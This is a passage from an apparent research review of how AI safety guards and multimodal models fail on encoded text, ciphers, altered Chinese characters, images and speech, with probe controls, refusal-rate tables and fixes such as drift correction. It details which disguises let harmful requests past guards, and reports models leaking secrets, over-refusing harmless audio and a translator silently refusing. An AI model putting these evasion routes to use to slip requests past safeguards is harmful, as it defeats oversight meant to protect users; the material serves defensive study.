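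The researchers took two measurements from a single pass through the guard. The first was the verdict, based on the raw values for "safe" and "unsafe". The second came from a linear probe on the guard's residual stream. They fitted the probe to plain text and applied it unchanged to the encoded requests. A probe fitted to encoded text could have picked up any difference between the two sets of requests, even if the guard hadn't decoded anything.

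The researchers tried the probe at two tokens in each of 32 layers and used the best of the 64 positions. They counted a harmful request as represented if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. This comparison removes any shift that the encoding causes in all the requests.

Together, the measurements give four outcomes for a harmful request.

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
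|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | Blocked on content | Represented but passed |
| Probe detects no harm | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

Zhang and colleagues call "represented but passed" a policy failure, which more safety training could fix. "Never decoded" is a capability failure, and more examples of correct verdicts wouldn't fix it because the guard's vectors lack the information a better decision rule would need. "Blocked without decoding" would suggest that the guard reacts to the text's unusual appearance.

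They also added a fifth label, "unmeasured", for encodings on which they couldn't trust the probe. Without that label, a probe that detected nothing would make every request that passed look like a capability failure.

### How the controls shrank the result

Researchers usually check a probe by shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and testing whether the real labels score better than the shuffled ones. By this test, the probe worked on 17 of 19 encodings in Llama Guard 3 and 12 of 19 in WildGuard, but further controls removed most of these results. A study without those controls would have concluded that both guards understood most of the encodings and let nearly all the harmful content through.

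| Encodings left after each control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling only among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Probe score well above its level on unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Different requests for fitting and testing the probe | 3 | 4 |
| More blocks on encoded harm than on harmless plain text after the same sentence | 3 | 3 |

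Length accounted for the largest reduction. Harmful requests averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and a difference remained under every encoding. Ranking the requests by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. The researchers shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, so the shuffled labels could still be partly predicted from length, and the probe had to do better than length alone would allow.

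For the next control, the researchers needed to know which encodings the guards could read. A guard can only give verdicts, so they asked the general models the guards were built on, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to write out the original requests. Llama recovered nothing in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral recovered nothing in 14. If the guards have the same limits, at least 10 of the 17 apparent successes in Llama Guard 3 and 7 of the 12 in WildGuard were false.

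The probe's scores on the unreadable encodings show how high it can score when there is no decoded content to detect. The researchers set a minimum two standard deviations above the average of those scores and dropped every encoding that fell below it. This removed the finding on which they had first built the study. Llama Guard 3 had seemed to represent 77 of 100 harmful requests in one cipher while blocking none, but Llama 3.1 couldn't decode any requests in that cipher. A faulty probe easily produces this pattern, because if a guard blocks nothing, every false detection counts as harm that the guard represented but let through.

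The fourth control tested whether the probe could be recognising familiar requests rather than detecting harm, since the researchers had fitted it to plain versions of the same 200 requests that it later scored in encoded form. They refitted it on half of the requests, tested it on encoded versions of the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

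The minimum score could not have revealed this error. A probe can only recognise a familiar request if the guard's vectors still identify it after encoding, which hardly happens with an unreadable cipher. Recognising familiar requests added 0.15 to 0.24 to the AUROC on surface encodings but less than 0.05 on unreadable ones. Without this effect, one surface encoding fell below the minimum for Llama Guard 3, scoring 0.706 against 0.707. That margin is tiny, but an unreadable cipher scored higher than this encoding in the same test.

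These controls all concern the probe, but the researchers also checked the guard's verdicts. An encoded request differs from a plain one both in its characters and in the sentence that announces the encoding, so they put that sentence in front of plain, harmless requests. With the sentence for one surface encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests, but it blocked only 25 of 100 harmful requests written in that encoding. Those 25 blocks can't count as evidence of detection, so the researchers dropped the encoding, along with 56 requests per 100 that WildGuard had apparently represented but passed.

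They also checked whether the guards were blocking requests based on length alone. On every remaining encoding, the guards separated harmful from harmless requests better than any rule that blocks only the longest or only the shortest requests.

### What remained

Three encodings survived for each guard: look-alike letters, invisible characters, and word reordering, which the researchers treated as a control because it leaves each word intact. Some of the block rates below come from subtracting the researchers' published differences.

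| Per 100 requests | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Harmful, represented but passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Guard 3* | | | |
| Plain text | 98 | 23 | – |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 39 | 3.3 |
| Invisible characters | 83 | 29 | 8.1 |
| *WildGuard* | | | |
| Plain text | 99 | 45 | – |
| Look-alike letters | 75 | 23 | 4.1 |
| Invisible characters | 71 | 23 | 6.8 |

Look-alike letters weaken WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 in different ways. WildGuard blocks 24 fewer harmful requests but also 22 fewer harmless ones, so it separates the two about as well as before. Its scores have probably fallen for all requests, and a lower threshold might restore much of the lost protection. Llama Guard 3 blocks 6 fewer harmful requests and 16 more harmless ones, so it has become worse at telling them apart, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

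For look-alike letters, the number of requests that a guard represented as harmful but still passed was sometimes zero, depending on how the researchers split the requests. They therefore claim a policy failure only for invisible characters, where it affected about 8 requests per 100 in Llama Guard 3 and 7 in WildGuard. Before they prevented the probe from relying on memory, the figures were 17 and 23. They treat the new figures as lower bounds, because a probe that can't rely on memory misses some of the harm that the guard represents.

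The cut-off can also count requests as represented when they are not, because it is set so that a quarter of harmless requests score above it. WildGuard passed 29 harmful requests containing invisible characters. If these scored no higher than harmless ones, about seven would still count as represented, which is almost exactly the number observed. Llama Guard 3 passed 17, of which about four would count by chance, compared with the 8.1 observed. There is therefore modest evidence that Llama Guard 3 represented the harm in some of the requests it passed, and almost none that WildGuard did.

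The AUROCs are better evidence that some information about harm survives. With invisible characters, the probe reached 0.77 in both guards on unseen requests, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 on plain text across the surviving encodings. But WildGuard may have passed mostly the requests in which that information was lost.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the guards use the information. They say their next experiment would test this by removing the probe's direction and checking whether the verdict changes. The results also come from one set of English requests and exceed the minimum score by only 0.05 to 0.14.

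The fourth outcome, blocked without decoding, almost never occurred, so the researchers found little sign that either guard reacts to the appearance of encoded text alone. But they counted these cases with a lenient cut-off and a probe that had already seen the requests. With the usual cut-off and unseen requests, the count rose from at most 4 per 100 to between 7 and 26. A probe that has not seen the requests misses more harm, which inflates the count, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the lower and higher counts.

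### Why the ciphers count as unmeasured

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of the 12 ciphers. Zhang and colleagues report these results as unmeasured, rather than as evidence that the guards couldn't read the ciphers, because a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. As with probes across languages, the guard may spread the information over several tokens, or extracting it may take a more complex classifier. Inability to read is still the most likely explanation for ciphers that the base model couldn't decode at all, but the probe can't confirm it.

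Surface encodings also differ from one another. On one of the five, one guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and the other blocked none. The probe failed the controls for both guards, so it is unknown whether the second guard failed to decode the text or decoded it and let it through.

A more direct test is to change what the model can read. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) applied probes developed on Llama 3.1 8B to text in five ciphers. They then trained the model to read the ciphers and applied the same probes without retraining them. The AUROC rose from about 0.60 to 0.9885, close to the 0.9990 for plain text.

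Even the untrained model's 0.60 may not reflect any understanding, since length alone gave 0.654 on the JailbreakBench requests. The improvement favours the concept hypothesis, because the probe worked on a new form of text as soon as the model could read it, without being trained on encoded examples. This result concerns what a model represents, though, and a guard with the same information could still return the wrong verdict.

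### Which encodings a model can read

If detecting encoded text depends on reading it, then it matters which encodings a model learns to read. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models reason better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data, and that further fine-tuning improves this ability only slowly. This is indirect evidence, because reasoning in a cipher is a different task from reading one. The finding resembles Somide's explanation for African languages, that accuracy rises with the amount of training text.

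If reading follows the same pattern, the gap between a guard and the model it protects should lie in encodings common enough for the larger protected model to learn but too rare for the smaller guard. Both should be able to read the most common encodings, and neither should be able to read the rarest. The two guards' small base models recovered at least some requests in seven and five of the 19 encodings, respectively. Nobody tested a frontier model on the same 19, so the size of the gap is unknown.

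Guo and colleagues describe slow improvement, while He and colleagues reached near-perfect detection after fine-tuning, but the two groups measured different abilities. Recognizing a dangerous request in a cipher may take much less fluency than solving a problem in it. If so, a guard could become useful in an encoding well before it could reason in it.

### Altered Chinese characters

Writers can disguise Chinese text in ways that don't work in English, because many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts. They can split a character into its parts or rebuild it from similar-looking symbols in other scripts. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 general models handle such text when instructed to act as moderators. The models came from six families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The test included no guard classifiers.

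The 980 messages came from three existing collections of Chinese text, and annotators labelled each one hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. Two people who saw the altered characters without the surrounding text identified 99% of them correctly. The altered characters are therefore true surface encodings, and lost information can't explain a model's failure to read them.

The researchers compared each altered message with its original, using the same model and instructions, in 176,916 pairs. The altered characters raised by 6.1 percentage points the share of harmful messages that models missed. False alarms on benign and context-dependent messages rose by 4.7 points. Some of the originals already contained disguised words, so the comparison may understate the effect on ordinary text.

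The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals, although overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points. The researchers' results for each label show that models chose the reference label for only about half of the originals. For every 100 messages, about 12 decisions went from right to wrong after the change, and about 7 went from wrong to right. Counting only the decisions that started out right, as Migone's bypass rate also does, makes unstable judgments look like damage from the disguise.

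Which words were altered also mattered. Annotators had marked the words that decided each message's label, such as an insult or the group it targets. Models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only those words changed, 81.6% when only the rest of the message changed, and 68.3% when both did. The number of altered characters explained little of the difference between the first two figures. Altering only the surrounding text still caused a fair number of errors, so the models weren't relying on the decisive words alone.

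The same shapes caused different problems as text than as a picture of text. The results below are averages across the models on a smaller, more balanced set of 157 messages.

| Correct decisions kept | Characters split into parts | Characters rebuilt from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 12 models | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Image, 10 models | 78.1% | 80.7% |

Rebuilt characters were harder than split ones in text but slightly easier in images. Their shapes are similar in both, so the extra difficulty in text probably comes from the unfamiliar character codes and the tokens they produce. Warning the models that the input might be disguised raised all four figures by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

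Wang and colleagues also asked each model to transcribe the visible text and write out the intended message before choosing a label, so they could find the first mistake. The model misread the text in 24.8% of cases, read it but recovered the wrong message in 12.0%, and recovered the message but chose the wrong label in 32.8%. It got every step right in 30.4%. These shares depend on how closely the transcription has to match the text, and misreadings ranged from 16.7% to 33.8% under looser and stricter rules.

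In that 32.8%, the models read the text correctly but labelled it wrongly, much like a guard that reads a request and passes it. The models also mislabelled about half of the originals, so many of these errors have nothing to do with the disguise. The annotators' labels are uncertain too. Their agreement before they settled their differences was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

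Models differed far more than one would guess from the averages. When the researchers rebuilt characters throughout the text, the best model kept 91.5% of its correct decisions and the worst kept 43.3%. Four of the families included both a full-size model and a lighter one, and in each the full-size model kept 2 to 19 points more. In a fifth family, however, a newer model with a small fraction of the parameters beat the larger one by 23 points. An operator who puts a light model in front of a full-size one from the same family may still create a gap that lets disguised requests through.

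### Frontier models as judges

An operator could avoid the mismatch by using a frontier model as the judge. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent GPT and GLM models as judges, including GPT-6 Astra, with Jev, a judge from the company TypeSafe AI that writes no text and only returns probabilities for questions set in advance. Neither design was more robust to encodings or translation. This part of the comparison left out guards such as Llama Guard 3, so it can't show whether a frontier model reads disguised text better than a small guard does.

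When the researchers translated harmful requests into Chinese, each of the six judges passed between 8% and 14% of the requests it had flagged in English, and the differences between judges were within the margin of error. Some of these decisions may have changed for reasons other than translation, since the GPT and GLM judges changed their decisions on 5 to 9% of requests when they received the same text again, while Jev did so on 1%.

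In the first version of the translation test, Jev had a large advantage, letting through 8% of the requests while the others let through 23 to 38%. Li and colleagues then discovered that the language model they used as a translator had silently refused 43% of the requests. The gap disappeared once they had a translation of every request. SafetyBench's developers had similar trouble with ChatGPT. Such refusals are hard to spot in a language the researchers can't read.

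## Images and speech

Developers usually build a model that accepts pictures or sound by attaching an encoder to a text model, and much of its safety training comes from the text stage. Such models can often describe a picture or follow a spoken request, so researchers can use images and speech to test inputs that the model can interpret but that its safety training mostly didn't cover. Ciphers and low-resource languages rarely allow this test.

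### How an image or a recording enters a language model

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design for handling images. A small network called a projection layer converts the image encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then processes the image and text vectors together. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, uses 576 of these vectors for each image.

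Developers train this system in two stages. They first freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the projection layer, using pictures with captions. The training loss for each picture is

L = −log P(caption | projected image),

which falls as the language model finds the correct caption more probable. Nothing in this loss requires the image vectors to resemble the vectors of the caption's words, as long as the right caption comes out. In the second stage, developers train all the parts together on questions and instructions about images. Unless they include harmful requests with images, refusal has to carry over from text.

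The open model Qwen2.5-Omni processes sound in a similar way, as *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model converts a recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. An encoder and a projection layer then turn the spectrogram into vectors in the same space as the text.

### Measuring the modality gap

The simplest measure of the modality gap is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. But two groups can have the same average and still differ in how widely they spread. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which compares averages and spread in every layer. For one layer, the distance between the image vectors (v) and the text vectors (t) is

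D = ‖μ_v − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_v + Σ_t − 2(Σ_v Σ_t)^½).

Here μ is a group's average vector, Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread in each direction, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. MIR is the logarithm of the sum of D over all layers, computed after rescaling each layer so that text vectors have an average length of 1. Without this rescaling, a model with longer vectors would seem to have a larger gap.

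If each vector were a single number, D would reduce to (μ_v − μ_t)² + (σ_v − σ_t)², where σ is the standard deviation. If text had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and images had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, D would be 9 + 1 = 10.

In one version of LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues found that image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. The model can still answer questions about images despite this gap.

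### The same request with and without an image

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often a model refuses when part of a request is moved into an image. They used 972 requests in eight harmful categories from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that presents each request both as text alone and as text with an image.

| Harmful requests refused (%) | Text only | Text and image | Drop in points |
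|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

The average drop for the four open models is 31.61 points. The two closed models lose somewhat less, but they are far from immune.

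Models might refuse the image versions less often because those versions are vaguer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The judges found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini examine the open models' answers to harmful image requests they hadn't refused. Between 83% and 98% of those answers addressed the harmful intent at least partly, so the models had mostly interpreted the requests correctly. However, most of these answers from LLaVA-NeXT were only partial. Both checks also rely on AI judges that were among the models tested.

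The size of the drop is uncertain because the study's refusal figures conflict. Later in the study, Zhang and colleagues tested the same open models on 772 of the 972 image requests and reported refusal rates of 25.39% for LLaVA-1.5 and 29.15% for LLaVA-NeXT. That is about 196 and 225 refusals, but the rates in the table correspond to only 6 and 39 among all 972 requests. The two sets of figures can't come from the same answers counted the same way. If the later rates are right for all four models and the text rates are unchanged, the average drop is about 19 points.

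A missing refusal does not always produce harm. In that later test, Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard that processes images, classified between 61% and 90% of the four models' answers as harmless, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-VL refused only 37% of the requests, but 86% of its answers were classified as harmless. The guard may have missed some harm, but the refusal rate alone exaggerates the danger.

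### Whether text refusal still works on images

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the cause inside the four open models. They computed a version of the harmfulness direction from text requests alone, including harmful requests only if the model refused them. They then moved the vectors of 20 harmless image requests along this direction until the model refused, and used the median distance to estimate the refusal boundary.

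In text, 92% of harmful requests lay beyond the boundary in Qwen2.5-VL and 89% in Llama 3.2 Vision. With images, these shares fell to 43% and 52%, respectively. In the two LLaVA models, they fell from about 32% to almost zero.

These positions are only correlational evidence, so the researchers also ran an intervention on 50 harmless image requests per model. A push along the text direction made the models refuse 68% to 92% of the requests. A push of the same size in the opposite direction made them refuse at most 8%, and one at right angles at most 18%. This is causal evidence that the text direction still controls refusal when the input includes an image, but it doesn't explain why harmful image requests fail to reach the boundary.

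The researchers then used 200 pairs of requests to train each model to move harmful image requests just past the boundary while keeping harmless ones in place. Refusal rose to at least 99% on the remaining 772 requests and on VLGuard, a separate test set. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of data reached 67% on average. The models' scores on two general image tests fell by only 1.1% and 1.6%, but those tests consist of ordinary questions, so they don't measure how often the models now refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

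The training succeeded with so little data that the models probably already had most of what they needed. But the data included harmful image requests, so this success can't show that text safety training alone would be enough if the images were represented differently.

### Shrinking the gap during training

Yang and colleagues tested whether the modality gap predicts unsafe answers. In several open models, they measured the gap, using MIR, and the rate of unsafe responses to 750 harmful prompts from the HADES test set, each paired with a related photograph. The unsafe-response rate had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 with the gap measured after the caption stage. The gaps at the two stages had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, which suggests that the gap arises early and persists.

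Yang and colleagues' sample is tiny. They refer to five models but name only four, two of which are versions of LLaVA-1.5. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the correlations of 0.71 and 0.78 could be due to chance. The models also differ in their data and design, and any of those differences could affect safety.

A training experiment offers better evidence. The researchers' method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the caption loss: the average squared distance between every image vector v and every vector t of the caption,

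L_total = L + α · (1/mn) ΣΣ ‖v_a − t_b‖².

The image has m vectors, the caption has n, and α sets the weight of the penalty. ReGap uses no safety examples.

| Average unsafe-response rate (%) | Usual training | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 39.5 | 30.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4 | 30.1 |

The MiniGPT-4 averages cover only HADES, because the model couldn't follow the instructions in the other two test sets. The researchers had trained it on an incomplete copy of its data, so its large improvement deserves less weight than the others.

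Yang and colleagues changed the training and then measured the result, so their study is causal evidence that the penalty makes these models safer. It also suggests that the gap is far from the whole explanation. Vicuna, the text model inside LLaVA-1.5, had an average unsafe-response rate of 12.4% without images. LLaVA's rate was 38 points higher, and ReGap removed 5.6 of those points. It removed 16.3 points on harmful text with real photographs, but only 0.2 on one test of requests written inside an image. Images may not account for all 38 points, because the second training stage also changes the language model and may weaken its refusals.

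The penalty's effect also depends on where developers apply it. Yang and colleagues tried it on the first three layers and on the last layer, instead of only on the vectors entering the model. Unsafe answers then fell by about 5 points on one version of HADES and rose by about 2 on another.

### Correcting the drift

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, intervened on the gap without retraining the model. They compared text requests with versions of the same requests that used images, sound or both. The drift, which they write as g_raw, is the average difference between the paired vectors.

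They also computed a refusal direction r from harmful text requests, by subtracting the average vector of those the model answered from the average of those it refused. Both groups are harmful, so r should reflect refusal more than harm. They then removed from the drift any part that lies along r:

g = g_raw − (g_raw · r / ‖r‖²) r.

Suppose r = (2, 0) and g_raw = (−1, 3). The part of the drift along r is (−1, 0), so g = (0, 3).

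In three open models, requests with more drift received more unsafe answers. The refused and answered requests also overlapped more along r, a pattern the researchers call safety geometry collapse. This evidence is only a correlation, so they tested for a causal effect by subtracting a multiple of g from the residual stream. In the example, subtracting half of g moves a request from (1, 4) to (1, 2.5) without changing its score along r. If the model then refuses, the intervention can't simply have added a refusal signal at that layer, so later layers must have processed the corrected vector differently.

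Stronger corrections generally produced fewer unsafe answers, which is good evidence that the drift contributes to the failures. The strongest corrections also damaged the models' general abilities. Guo and colleagues therefore apply a small trial correction to each input first. If it moves the later layers clearly towards refusal, which happens mostly with harmful inputs, the method applies a larger correction. This method is also called ReGap, but it is unrelated to the training penalty of the same name.

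| Unsafe-response rate (%), before / after correction | Images | Audio | Video | Average of all input types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 82.1 / 17.1 | 56.6 / 8.9 | 65.6 / 34.0 | 65.7 / 20.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 86.4 / 30.6 | 57.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 63.0 | 64.1 / 27.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 83.8 / 48.5 | 20.8 / 8.8 | 74.4 / 12.0 | 54.5 / 27.5 |

Overall scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than three points, so the models weren't just producing garbled replies. But the correction had little effect on MiniCPM-o on MM-SafetyBench, where its unsafe-response rate fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%.

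The correction needs matched requests to estimate the drift, but it doesn't train the model to refuse images, so the refusals it recovers must come from safety training the model already had. This favours the concept hypothesis, since that training applies to images once their vectors lie closer to those of text. Missing coverage could also explain many of the unsafe answers that remain, such as 48.5% on images for Qwen3-Omni.

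### What image guards learned to see

A text guard in front of a multimodal model judges only the text of the input. When *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, tested guards on requests with images, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard received only the text. Three newer guards could read the images, but received only the text when a request came with a video.

Meta built Llama Guard 4 (2025) to cover both text and images with one guard. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta cut down a general model, Llama 4 Scout, and fine-tuned it to classify content. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that the training data came from two earlier guards, one for text and one for images. Meta added multi-image examples, along with text in other languages that was either written by experts or translated. Google's ShieldGemma 2, also from 2025, extended a family of text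 guards to image moderation, as *Opir* (2026) notes.

The number of guards that read images has grown quickly since then. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares eight families of them, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Others from 2026 include SingGuard, which an operator can adapt to a new policy, and Shieldstral, which has only three billion parameters. GuardReasoner-Omni accepts text, images, video and audio. The number of test sets has grown too. *PGuard* uses eight sets of harmful image-and-text inputs, plus three of ordinary image requests to check for false alarms.

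### Harm that appears only in combination

A guard that reads both text and images can still miss a threat that arises only from their combination. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tests general vision models on harmless images paired with harmless captions that become harmful together. Each harmful pair is matched with a similar pair, altered so that the combination is harmless. The models described the image and the caption reliably but often failed to connect them, and their verdicts changed little when the decisive detail changed. Training on labelled pairs greatly improved detection of similar pairs but carried over poorly to other kinds of harm, as the coverage hypothesis predicts.

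*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) examines sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful as a group. In the test below, the researchers joined each set into one picture. The false-alarm rates are 100% minus the published rates for safe sets.

| | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Four commercial moderation services | 10.5–30.0% | 3.5–16.7% |
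| InternVL3 8B, a general model | 61.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model | 71.4% | 9.8% |

InternVL3 is smaller than Llama Guard 4 but caught more than six times as many unsafe sets, so size can't explain Llama Guard 4's low detection rate. Llama Guard 4 flags few sets, safe or unsafe, and would catch more unsafe ones with a lower threshold. A rough estimate, assuming its scores for safe and unsafe sets follow bell curves with the same spread, is that it would catch about 29% of unsafe sets at InternVL3's false alarm rate. That is still less than half the share InternVL3 caught.

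Llama Guard 4's training may therefore have left out this kind of harm, or taught it to judge each object in a picture separately. The difference in instructions may also matter, because an operator can tell a general model to consider images together, while Llama Guard 4 applies categories it has already learned.

### Transcripts or sound

A guard for speech can process either a transcript or the audio itself. Transcription is common because it lets operators reuse any text guard. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts in its evaluation because judges that process audio directly still perform worse.

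*AudioGuard* (2026) points out that speech recognition gets some words wrong and drops punctuation, so transcripts differ from the clean text that guards are usually trained on. To train their text guard on such errors, AudioGuard's developers turned training text into synthetic speech and transcribed it again. The system's second classifier checks the sound itself, including the voice and background noises, for risks.

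### Spoken requests across languages

Safety testing of speech models rarely covers languages other than English. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 models that take spoken instructions. Eleven had documented safety tests in named languages, and only three of those models had tests in a language besides English.

To fill the gap, 52 researchers recorded and wrote requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Of these, 26 agreed to publication, which left 3,414 entries. Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models on this set, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The unsafe-response rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. The worst open model reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points more than in English. All five languages have plenty of training text, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

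Each request came in several forms. In the spoken form, a participant read the harmful statement aloud and typed a short follow-up question. In another form, the whole request was in text, with a recording of silence or background noise attached. Most of the open models gave unsafe or borderline answers more often to text with such a recording than to text alone, and more often still to the spoken form.

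The comparison with silence and noise is the more informative of the two because the words stay the same. For one open model, a meaningless recording raised the share of unsafe or borderline answers by up to 20 points. Yang and colleagues describe the same effect with blank images, which can lead a model to answer harmful text that it would otherwise refuse. Since the harmful words are still in the text and a silent recording contains nothing to decode, a shift in the model's internal vectors is a better explanation than a failure to understand the request.

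Other models lose almost no protection in speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight versions of six models on openly harmful requests in English and Chinese, given as text and as synthetic speech. When the requests made no attempt to trick the models, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English text requests and 92.1% of requests in clean speech.

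The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Qwen3-Omni did well in both studies and was the only open model in RedVox that was mostly unaffected by added audio. The choice of requests also matters, since Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni gave unsafe answers to 20.8% of their harmful audio requests.

A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still lose other safeguards in speech. Wang and colleagues also asked models to repeat, reformat or save account numbers, passwords and similar secrets, which the models should have withheld. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clean speech. The open models disclosed secrets slightly less often in speech than in text, but did so in more than 60% of cases in both.

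### Accents and tone of voice

Evidence on accents is thin. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native speakers of English using all their recordings, including unpublished ones. In five of the eight models, the difference was negligible or not statistically significant. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more answers that were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. Savoldi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that found strong effects with synthetic voices, but their own comparison has limited statistical power.

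Wang and colleagues included many accents but discarded any synthetic clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. The filter keeps the spoken and written requests comparable, but it also removes the clips in which an accent was most likely to cause transcription errors. A guard that relies on transcripts would have to judge requests like these too. Some of the errors may come from the speech synthesiser, so the rates may differ for real speakers.

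The way a request is spoken can also change a verdict when it shouldn't. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often audio models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of these requests in a male voice and 41.8% of the same requests in a female voice. Faster speech led to more refusals from Gemini 2.5 but fewer from MiMo-V2-Omni. A guard that reads an accurate transcript instead of processing the audio would have the advantage of treating all these versions alike.

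### What a transcript leaves out

Sometimes the voice contains the only sign of danger. In the second part of their test, Wang and colleagues used requests that are harmless in writing, such as how to drill holes in a wall, and changed only the voice or the background. If a child asks about drilling, the assistant should notice that the speaker is a child and suggest finding an adult. For comparison, the researchers gave three text models the same words with the missing fact written out, such as the speaker being a child.

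| Answers that mention the risk and warn or decline | Best speech model | Best text model with the fact in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker slurs their words | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| Unsafe content in the background audio | 50.9% | 100.0% |
| Speaker is a child | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| A child is audible in the background | 49.3% | 99.5% |
| Speaker is angry and asks about a dangerous tool | 20.0% | 88.8% |

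A guard that reads only the words cannot catch any of these cases, and a model that hears the audio may also miss them. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked, even with instructions that the voice and background might matter. The leading models could usually identify the cue in the audio when the researchers asked about it directly. Like some models faced with harmful requests in Swahili, they seem to have had the information but not acted on it.

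Most of the voices were synthetic, but using recordings of people reading the same scripts changed the average scores by only about three points. A cautious answer counts only if it mentions the child, the anger or whatever else signals the risk, so some answers not counted in the table's percentages may have been safe. Acting on a voice also risks misjudging the speaker, since slurred speech can come from a disability as well as from drink.

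Better alignment between sound and text would help a model apply its text safeguards to speech, but Chen and colleagues found in February 2026 that it also transfers the weaknesses of those safeguards.

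## What accuracy on training-like inputs implies for other inputs

A classifier that scores well on English test prompts may score well or badly in Tamil, in a cipher or in speech. Learning theory's standard guarantees of accuracy on new examples apply only if those examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. A new language or format breaks this condition, and so can a new collection of ordinary prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors. Its AUROC was 0.997 on unseen prompts from the training datasets, but 0.912 on prompts from datasets left out of training. The chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scored below a randomly chosen harmless one therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

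### A bound on the error in a new language

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a classifier's accuracy in one domain implies for another. They call the domain that supplied the training data the source and the one where the classifier will work the target. Their opening example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. For a guard, the source could be English prompts and the target Swahili ones. For every classifier h in a given family,

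ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

ε_T(h) is the guard's error rate on Swahili prompts, meaning the share it mislabels, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on English prompts.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change from English to Swahili. Half the divergence is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between a pair's disagreement rates in the two languages. If two possible guards disagree on 2% of English prompts and 42% of Swahili ones, half the divergence is at least 0.40. These guards would get nearly the same results on English tests, so we can't use those tests to determine which one the training produced.

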